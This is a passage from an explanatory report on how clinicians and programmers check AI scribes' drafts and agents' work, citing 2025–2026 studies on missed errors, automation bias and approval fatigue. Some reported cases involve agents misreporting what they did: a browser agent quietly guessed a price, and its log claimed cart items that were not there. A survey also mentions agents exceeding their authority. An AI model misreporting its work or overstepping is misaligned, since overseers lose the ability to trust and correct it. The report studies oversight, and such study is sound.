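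Some evidence points the other way. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) cites 2022 work by Cheng and colleagues that linked limits on copy-paste to better inpatient care. This link does not show that the limits caused the improvement, since hospitals that restrict copying may differ in other ways.

### Whether AI scribes lengthen notes

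Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which record the conversation with the patient and draft a note from it. This could reduce copying, because the draft starts from today's conversation instead of yesterday's note. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether AI scribes make notes longer or shorter.

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20,000 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Notes written with an AI scribe averaged 13,629 characters, compared with 7,932 for notes written without any scribe in the same period. Notes by human scribes were even longer, averaging 16,252 characters. This suggests that the extra length comes from having a scribe, whether human or AI, write down the whole conversation.

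The increase was much smaller in *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which followed 92 clinicians in California before and after they started using a scribe. Their average progress note grew by 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, while the time they spent on notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. Some of the research reviewed in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* also found increases of 30 to 50 words or 542 characters.

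In an emergency department, by contrast, notes written with an AI scribe were 690 characters shorter after adjusting for differences between patients (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*). Doctors chose when to use the scribe and used it more for younger and less seriously ill patients, so the adjustment may not have removed all of the bias. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* adds that a shorter note may be more efficient or may omit something relevant.

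Length is a poor guide to repetition, since a longer note could be entirely new. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) measured copying directly across 14 emergency departments. They estimated that 9.4% of notes written with AI contained copied-forward text, compared with 18.3% of other notes. Clinicians also typed 722 fewer characters per note, but the notes were not necessarily shorter, because the AI's own text replaced some of that typing.

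Kashiouris and colleagues did not check whether the notes were accurate. Togunwa and Platt (2026) argue in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* that AI errors may be harder to see than clinicians' errors because they are more uniform and stand out less.

AI can also add another kind of repetition when its summaries of earlier notes become part of the record, much as compaction restates an agent's earlier work. Liu and colleagues added such summaries to the records of 300 hospital patients, then asked AI models to summarise each stay. When the added summaries made up half of the record, another model rated the models' summaries 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale than it did with the same amount of copied human text. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between runs, and the experiment did not include human readers.

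Rewording copied notes with AI made no difference, so the problem was the summaries' content, not their style. Reworded repetition is also hard to count, because the ten-word method that Steinkamp and colleagues used would treat most of a reworded summary as new text.

### Five days of notes

The invented note below concerns a man in hospital with an infected foot. His doctor wrote the first version on day 1 and copied it forward each morning. This is the full note for day 4.

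> **Patient:** 71-year-old man with diabetes, admitted with an infected right foot.
>
> **History:** Five days of redness and swelling before admission. Fever at home. No injury that he remembers. Wife says he often walks barefoot.
>
> **Past history:** Type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, knee replacement in 2019.
>
> **Allergies:** Penicillin (hives).
>
> **Medicines:** Vancomycin, insulin, heparin, amlodipine, atorvastatin, paracetamol as needed.
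>
> **Examination:** Alert and comfortable. Heart sounds normal. Chest clear. Abdomen soft. Right foot red and warm to the ankle, with a small ulcer under the big toe. Pulses present in both feet.
>
> **Assessment and Plan:**
>
> 1. Foot infection. Likely started from the ulcer. Continue vancomycin. Will obtain MRI to look for infection in the bone. Wound nurse to see daily.
> 2. Diabetes. Sugar levels above target at home. Continue insulin and check levels before meals.
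> 3. Kidneys. Creatinine 1.9, was 1.0 on admission. Stop vancomycin and change antibiotic.
> 4. Blood pressure. Controlled. Continue amlodipine.
> 5. Clot prevention. Daily heparin injection until he is walking.
> 6. Going home. Lives with wife, two flights of stairs. Physiotherapist to assess. Aim for discharge when the redness has gone down and he can walk safely.
> 7. Resuscitation status. Full treatment.
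> 8. Contacts. Wife visits every afternoon and would like a daily update from the team. Daughter lives abroad and will telephone the ward on Sunday evening.

Only the line about the kidneys is new. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing, and vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage them. The other lines come to 200 words and are the same every day, so the four copies from day 2 to day 5 surround one changed line with 800 repeated words. Here is the same series with only the differences:

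| Day | Change since the previous note |
|---|---|
| 1 | First note (206 words) |
| 2 | None |
| 3 | None |
| 4 | **Old:** Kidneys. Creatinine 1.0, normal. Recheck daily. **New:** Kidneys. Creatinine 1.9, was 1.0 on admission. Stop vancomycin and change antibiotic. |
| 5 | None |

At 238 words a minute, reading all five notes in full would take over four minutes, while reading the first note plus the differences would take about one. If each note were 886 words, the Seattle average, the full series would take about 19 minutes. Real notes are harder to compare because a new note often mixes rearranged pieces of earlier ones, as *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* explains.

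The differences make the kidney result very hard to miss, but they don't show a line that should have changed and didn't. If the patient had his MRI on day 2, "Will obtain MRI" is out of date in every later note but never appears among the differences. "Continue vancomycin" doesn't appear either, although it has contradicted the kidney line since day 4 and could lead a nurse to give another dose.

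Suppose also that the penicillin allergy is really his wife's. This error appears five times in the full series and once in the shortened one. A reader of the shortened version is less likely to take repetition for confirmation, but would still have to ask the patient to discover the mistake.

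## What clinicians catch when they check an AI's draft

In principle, a doctor has to check every line of an AI scribe's draft against what happened during the visit before putting it in the patient's record under their own name. They can't skip whatever seems irrelevant, as they could when reading a colleague's note. Eye trackers are hard to use in a working clinic, but scribe software can store both the draft and the finished note, so researchers can see what the doctor changed.

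### How much clinicians edit

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis tried an AI scribe and used it for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers edit data for 960 of them. In those notes, the physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the drafts unchanged.

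Physicians varied widely around the median, with individual averages from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty accounts for some of the variation. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), although the second figure comes from only 21 notes. Personal habit probably matters too. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) classes 84.5% of clinicians as moderate editors and 13.5% as heavy ones. The heavy editors' changes were seven to eight times as large, probably because they restructured whole drafts.

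Clinicians delete and add sentences much more often than they reword them. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares 62,811 AI-drafted sections with their finished versions. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences (an average of 3.4 per section), added 165,939 (2.6 per section) and replaced 52,542.

### What an edit shows about reading

Clinicians edit AI drafts most heavily in the Assessment and Plan, the section that hospital doctors read most slowly. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the editing result in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, citing *From conversation to chart*, their earlier comparison of AI drafts with finished notes.

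This fits the idea that edits show where clinicians pay attention, but clinicians also edit the plan for other reasons. When Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians, 17 talked about keeping the record accurate, while 25 talked about billing, legal or evidence requirements and 26 about making notes more professional and quicker to review. One explained that an assessment has to describe a patient's nerve damage as "likely due to" diabetes, not simply caused by it. A neurosurgeon described making sure the note recorded enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation. Such edits may be necessary, but they don't show that the clinician checked the rest of the note.

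Most edits concern clinical facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same team coded 713 edits from 200 notes. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses. Some edits fell into more than one category.

When clinicians change a fact in an AI's draft, they are sometimes adding information the AI did not have rather than correcting its mistake. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, used language models to analyse edits to the Assessment and Plan from 30,000 visits. They estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's inputs did not support. The doctor might have added a recent laboratory result, or something a nurse mentioned after the recording ended. The AI could not have known either,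 so such an edit is weak evidence of how closely the doctor read the draft.

The Davis pilot also suggests that physicians edit many drafts without finding anything wrong with them. They had no quality concerns about 68% of the 356 drafts they rated, yet in the edit data they left only about 15% of drafts unchanged. The ratings and the edit data cover different sets of notes, but the gap is too wide for error correction to explain most of the editing.

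A passage that a clinician left alone is even harder to interpret. Suppose a draft states that a patient has had knee pain "for several weeks". If the patient said that, a doctor who checked the sentence and a doctor who never looked at it will leave identical records. If the patient actually said six months, the doctor may have missed the error, or noticed it and decided that it would not affect the treatment.

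Editing rates are still useful for spotting change. Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor the share of unedited notes for signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant. But calculating a catch rate, the share of known problems that reviewers find, requires knowing where the problems are, so researchers insert errors into the drafts.

### Drafts with known errors

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from simulated patients. They could edit each reply before sending it. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

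- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the reply and still left the error in. Anyone judging their work by the percentage of words changed would have counted those replies as reviewed.

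According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 physicians dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This is one route to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It is also fairly reasonable, since a doctor who has just approved ten good replies has some grounds for expecting the eleventh to be good, and fully checking every reply would use up much of the time the drafts save.

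The physicians may have taken less care than they would at work because no real patient was at risk. They also all worked from AI drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the child's ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

Specialists did somewhat better in an experiment by May and colleagues, but they still missed more than half of the errors. The researchers had added these errors to synthetic cancer records. They included wrong chemotherapy regimens and laboratory values that did not fit the rest of the record. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports how many errors the specialists and three AI models found in complex discharge summaries.

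| Reader | Share of inserted errors found |
|---|---|
| Oncology specialists (average) | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% |
| GPT o4-mini-high | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, a model that runs locally | 35.6% |

These figures suggest that a long clinical summary is hard to check, even for people who know the subject and are looking for mistakes. They do not measure trust in AI, because the task was to find errors in a document regardless of who wrote it.

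The best model had a much higher catch rate than the specialists, but a catch rate doesn't account for false alarms. A model that flagged every line would catch every error and still be useless. Targeted Oncology mentions false positives and inappropriate corrections as remaining concerns. Inserted errors may also be easier for a model to spot than the ambiguities in a real patient's record, because a researcher has to make each inserted error definite enough to score.

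### Fewer edits, more errors left

Polished writing could make checking harder even when readers don't know an AI wrote it. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, collected two accounts of each of 100 hospital stays. The patient's own clinicians had written one, and a language model generated the other from the notes.

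Ten residents then edited both versions without knowing who or what had written them. For each patient, they had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to improve each summary. The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI's summaries and 44.8% in the physicians'.

Eight attending physicians, also unaware of the source, then compared the edited pairs. Two of them assessed each pair, which gave 200 judgements on each aspect of quality. On freedom from false or erroneous statements, the results were:

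| Judgement | Share of 200 |
|---|---|
| No difference | 64.5% |
| Physician's version better | 26.0% |
| AI's version better | 9.5% |

The summaries that residents changed less tended to contain more errors after editing. In 43 of the 52 judgements that favoured the physician's version, it was rated only slightly better. The attendings rated the AI's versions as more complete, and the overall quality scores did not differ reliably.

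In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, lead author William Small discussed the result in terms of automation bias and warned that an AI's text can convince clinicians that it is correct. That may well be true, but the experiment can't establish it. The residents did not know which summaries came from the AI, so trust in machines could have affected them only if they guessed which ones did. Because the attendings judged only the edited versions, it is also unclear whether the residents missed a larger share of the AI's errors or the AI's drafts had more errors to begin with.

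The time limit must have contributed. The AI's summaries averaged 282 words, which take about 70 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. That left less than two minutes to check facts and make changes, too little to search several days of notes. The residents could correct anything that conflicted with what they remembered from their ten minutes with the record, but had to accept or delete the rest.

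Many of the errors were in the order of events. The older GPT models in the tool could not process a whole record at once, so the tool worked from summaries of summaries and often mixed up the dates. A summary with two treatments in the wrong order still reads smoothly, and each sentence may be true on its own. Small and colleagues say that newer models no longer need this workaround, and NYU Langone has since linked the facts in its drafts to the original notes.

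### Why omissions are harder to catch

Physicians in the Davis pilot reported omissions more often than any other problem. They found at least one omission in 18% of the drafts they rated and hallucinations (statements the AI made up) in 11.5%. In 9.3%, they found that the AI got something said during the visit wrong or attributed it to the wrong person.

In the pilot, one draft included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had never proposed. Another left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Physicians gave both errors the second-highest severity rating. A doctor reviewing the first draft can see the aspirin instruction and object to it, but to catch the second error, the doctor has to remember what the patient said and notice that it is missing.

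Checking a draft for omissions also usually takes more work than checking it for false statements. A reviewer can check for false statements by looking for the source of each sentence in the draft. To check for omissions, the reviewer has to go through the source and decide whether each thing in it belongs in the draft. The transcript of a visit or the records of a hospital stay are usually far longer than the summary, and most of that text is rightly left out.

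O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, give rates that make the comparison more concrete. They report hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript of the visit. Major errors, which could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, made up 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions. Suppose that a visit produces 200 sentences of conversation and a 40-sentence note:

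Hallucinations: 40 × 0.0147 ≈ 0.6, of which 0.6 × 0.44 ≈ 0.3 are major

Omissions: 200 × 0.0345 = 6.9, of which 6.9 × 0.167 ≈ 1.2 are major

A hallucination is more likely to be dangerous than an omission, but in this example there would be about four times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. That ratio depends heavily on the lengths made up for the example, and error rates will vary between scribes. A reviewer who checks only the sentences in the draft would still miss most of the serious errors.

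The direct evidence that reviewers catch fewer omissions is weaker than this reasoning. O'Kane and colleagues conclude from simulation studies only that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, only five of the 20 physicians flagged the reply that overlooked the child's ketoacidosis. But at least 13 also missed the misspelled drug name and the outdated vaccine advice, both visible on the screen. With four errors and 20 physicians, a difference of one or two people is weak evidence that omissions are harder to catch.

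Clinicians can notice omissions in some circumstances. The Davis physicians had been at the visit, usually rated the draft within a day, and were asked specifically whether anything was missing. The Davis figures would not include omitted details that the physician had also forgotten, so the true rate may be above 18%. Several of the clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed said they routinely add symptoms the patient had denied, because the AI tends to leave them out.

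Omissions are harder to catch for a clinician who wasn't there. A resident who receives an AI summary of a patient's week in hospital, most of it on other people's shifts, has no memory of those shifts to compare it with. If the summary leaves out an abnormal scan, the resident won't discover it by reading the plan more slowly.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits, suggests that different types of error tend to occur in different parts of the draft. Reviewers therefore can't compensate by concentrating on one part, either. Those models are old now, and newer ones may make their errors in different places.

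### What review does remove

O'Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are the percentages of notes containing such an error, review corrected about seven of every eight affected notes.

Speech recognition errors, however, are easier to catch than errors in an AI summary. The software transcribes what the doctor said, so its typical mistake is a misheard word, which often makes the sentence look odd. A language model summarising a conversation writes fluent sentences even when they are wrong, and can omit a whole topic without leaving a visible gap. The figure also covers human review in general and may not represent what one hurried clinician would catch.

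The physicians in the Davis pilot found potentially serious errors in 19 of the 356 drafts they rated, or 5.3%. If the same rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts in two months would have contained such an error. Physicians could evidently recognise these errors when prompted by a survey. But the pilot did not include a check of the finished notes against the recordings, so it is unknown whether physicians corrected the errors as reliably in routine work.

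Notes that clinicians write themselves are imperfect too. O'Kane and colleagues found that, in direct comparisons, AI tools were less likely than clinicians to leave information out but more likely to add irrelevant or invented detail. A clinic that stops using its AI scribe because of hallucinations might therefore end up with more omissions.

Physicians did much better at rejecting bad advice in a simulated intensive care unit in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians examined each patient, read the chart and chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug before seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with doses far too high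 or too low.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones, so part of their success came from general caution, though they clearly distinguished between safe and unsafe recommendations.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports data from eye-tracking glasses worn by 19 of the physicians. The screen with the AI's advice drew an average of 962 fixations (pauses of the eye) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four explanations of the advice, such as the patient data that had supposedly influenced it most. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in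 safe ones, which was not a reliable difference.

The experiment was too small to rule out that physicians look more at explanations when they most need them. The explanations were also identical for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so reading them more closely might not have helped. There is stronger evidence that physicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they looked at them, so a hospital that asks its staff whether they use such a feature may get a misleading answer.

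The physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues had thought they might, if they were investigating what was wrong. The physicians probably didn't need to, because each had already chosen a dose and could compare the AI's number with it.

The task was also easier than checking a draft because the unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients. But the order of the steps probably mattered too. The physicians in the messaging experiment received an answer with each question, and a doctor who has not yet decided what is wrong with the child has no diagnosis of their own to compare with "stomach bug."

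## What people miss when they check an agent's work

People usually give a task to an agent to avoid doing it themselves, so they rarely have their own answer to compare with the result. The physicians who received a drafted reply with each patient's message were in a similar position. People checking an agent's work do have a record of how it reached its answer, which should make checking easier. In 2026, several research teams tested how well people check such work, mostly on tasks that take minutes.

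### A price the agent could not find

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each, the last two of which tested new review screens. In the first study, employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, whose agent works in a web browser. The screen lists the agent's plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, next to a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots.

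Participants ran three tasks at once with the agent: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the person and the agent together.

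| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza order | 9 | 1 |
| Tuna appetizers | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The calculation multiplies that price by four visits, so an error of $5 changes the saving by $20, but the total looks just as plausible. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed, one because the system prompted them and one because they happened to be watching.

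Most participants checked in a way that could not have caught these errors. Four concentrated on the final result rather than the trace, and another four looked further only if something in the result seemed unlikely or wrong. This can catch an absurd total but not a slightly wrong ticket price. Participants who had doubts did not always check them. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

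Reading the trace would not always have helped, because it could be wrong too. The participant with the failed pizza order had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

These error rates are weak evidence of how reliable agents usually are, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors. Some participants also saw a fault and accepted it. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough.

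### Seventy-one silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely where checking fails. In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that triggers no warning and passes the displayed checks.

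Participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. One participant left no usable record for a final task, so the results cover 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants found and fixed 28 of the defects, or 39%.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Found and fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
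|---|---|---|---|
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Merge duplicate class labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
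| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The catch rate varied about ninefold between tasks, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

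Dissanayake and colleagues then traced how far each attempt got. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, so few simply accepted the code. But they examined a risk that followed from the task's requirements in only 40 tasks. They produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35, recognised it in 30, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

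| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect another way | 2 |

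Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal that the code ignores refunds. Testing a cancelled charge is relevant to the task, but it would miss the fault because the code handles cancellations correctly. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, and seeing that the balance is not zero.

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants did nothing aimed at a particular risk, though many took general precautions. One asked the agent to handle edge cases (unusual inputs that often break code), and another had it write tests and then ran them. These steps are sensible, but they leave the agent to decide what could be wrong with its own work. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example did not test whether capital letters mattered, tested this, and saw the code fail.

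The five attempts in which participants overlooked their own evidence are a different problem. The evidence was already in front of them, so displaying it more prominently might not have helped.

### What confidence, time and gaze reveal

After each task, the programmers rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher after successes than after failures (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second), so it was a poor guide to whether a solution had succeeded.

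Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for defects they resolved and 3.49 for those they didn't. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they resolved. However, people gave these ratings afterwards, so finding and repairing a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

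*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports similar overconfidence in a larger group. In the study, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code stating what must be true of the result). They judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, which is about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

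Programmers in a follow-up study often compared an assertion with the function's description, clause by clause. Reviewers who check this way can miss an error in how the clauses work together. For example, one function returns the numbers that two lists share, without duplicates. The faulty assertion mentions every requirement (sorted, in both lists, appearing once) but fails if the first list contains a shared number twice.

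The time participants spent on a task was a clearer sign of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. But some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, and a longer review didn't guarantee success. The class-times task took 8.7 minutes on average and only one person in twelve resolved it, while the refunds task took 6.1 minutes and nine did.

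When participants resolved a defect, they also spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking, which a system that measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes would miss.

Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, but gaze did not reliably indicate success. Across all the tasks, people made fewer eye pauses per minute when they resolved a defect. However, the 16 people who resolved only one of the two defects made more eye pauses per minute on the one they resolved. These figures cover eye movement over a whole task and don't show whether anyone looked at the faulty line. They give reason to doubt that software could detect poor checking from general eye movements, but looking at the right line may still matter a great deal.

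*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) measured reviewers' gaze on particular passages. The researchers asked 32 software professionals to review four Python files averaging 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and rotated the labels, so a passage labelled for some reviewers was unlabelled for others.

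Reviewers looked longer at labelled code. For one complex 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The length of their eye jumps did not change, which the researchers take to mean that reviewers scanned the code no more thoroughly, although many said they had. That may be too harsh, since looking longer at difficult code is also a way of being careful. The researchers had put faults in the files but did not score whether reviewers found them, so we don't know whether the extra time was useful.

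### How long a warning lasts

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, an obvious failure did not, overall, make people check the next result more carefully. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before an obvious failure and 40% of those that came after one.

How soon the silent defect followed the agent's failure seemed to matter more. Participants resolved the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Several participants said in interviews that they became suspicious after the agent failed, and a single good result may have been enough to restore their trust.

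That second figure comes from only six people and is oddly low. If the warning had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. Perhaps a task that went smoothly after a failure made people less careful than they had been at the start, or these six people were unusual. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result only suggestive.

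Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. Halfway through, they saw the results for their first three solutions. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before this and 18 of 35 afterwards. They were no more likely to do an extra check, but their checks worked better, and they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%.

One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and began to look for traps. Practice probably accounts for some of the improvement, because every participant received the results, leaving no comparison group. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. In ordinary work, reviewers may never get this feedback.

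### How developers check agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, most of whom had seven or more years of programming experience. The developers put much of their effort into preparing before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing on a plan with it and dividing large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning while it ran.

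They reviewed the finished work far more often, but relied on shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, explanations and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary because no one can follow everything an agent does. Developers also varied the shortcuts with the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on their knowledge of the code in meetings. A third argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests covered everything the product should do.

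That is a fair argument, but the condition is hard to meet. The programmers who missed silent defects had an explicit warning that their checks were incomplete, and some still took a pass as proof that the code was correct. Reading every line isn't always enough either. One interviewed developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, thought the code "looked legit," and released it.

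Scientists who write code with AI also rely on running it to check it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of respondents described running the code to see whether it worked without errors, 22.5% described inspecting its output and 19.4% described reading it. Only 7.5% described comparing the result with one they already had. Code that runs may still contain a silent defect, which by definition does not stop it from running. These figures come from respondents' own descriptions, so they leave out any check a respondent did not mention.

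Repeated checking may also wear people down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who see many permission requests start to approve them without looking. It also cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. Experienced users may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong, which is efficient as long as the problem is visible.

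The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long-term use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires, though much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI use. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), some developers said they had become less cautious over time, while others said checking took them longer.

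*When Help Hurts*, a CHI 2026 map summary of research by Fan and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 60 people worked faster and more accurately on Python tasks with AI help, and reported a lower workload. Yet their stress and fatigue increased from task to task, and the work of checking and repairing the AI's output partly explained the increase.

People may not notice this effort. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read code with and without an AI chatbot. Every few seconds a small motor vibrated against the student's arm or shoulder, and the student pressed a button. A slower response suggests that the main task is using more attention. The students responded 11.2% more slowly when they had the chatbot, but their own ratings of the workload did not change. They were still 6.9% slower during the following quiz,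 which they took without the chatbot. Some said they had skimmed the code or read the chatbot's explanation instead.

This suggests that reviewers may be poor judges of how tired they are, just as they are poor judges of what they have missed. It does not show that AI help made the students worse at understanding code, because most of them scored near the maximum with or without it.

Surveys have a related weakness, because users cannot report failures they never noticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about failures such as agents exceeding their authority or misreporting what they had done. The users' impression was that the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice, which is worrying if true.

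### Why a reasonable process persuades people

When participants in a later study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But a reasonable process is nearly as common in wrong runs as in right ones. For the aquarium task, the sensible steps are to look up the ticket prices, multiply by the number of visits, look up the cost of the passes and subtract. An agent that guesses one of the prices can follow the same steps.

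Suppose that 80% of an agent's answers are right, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 90% of the wrong ones. The chance that an answer is right, given a reasonable-looking process, is then:

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.81

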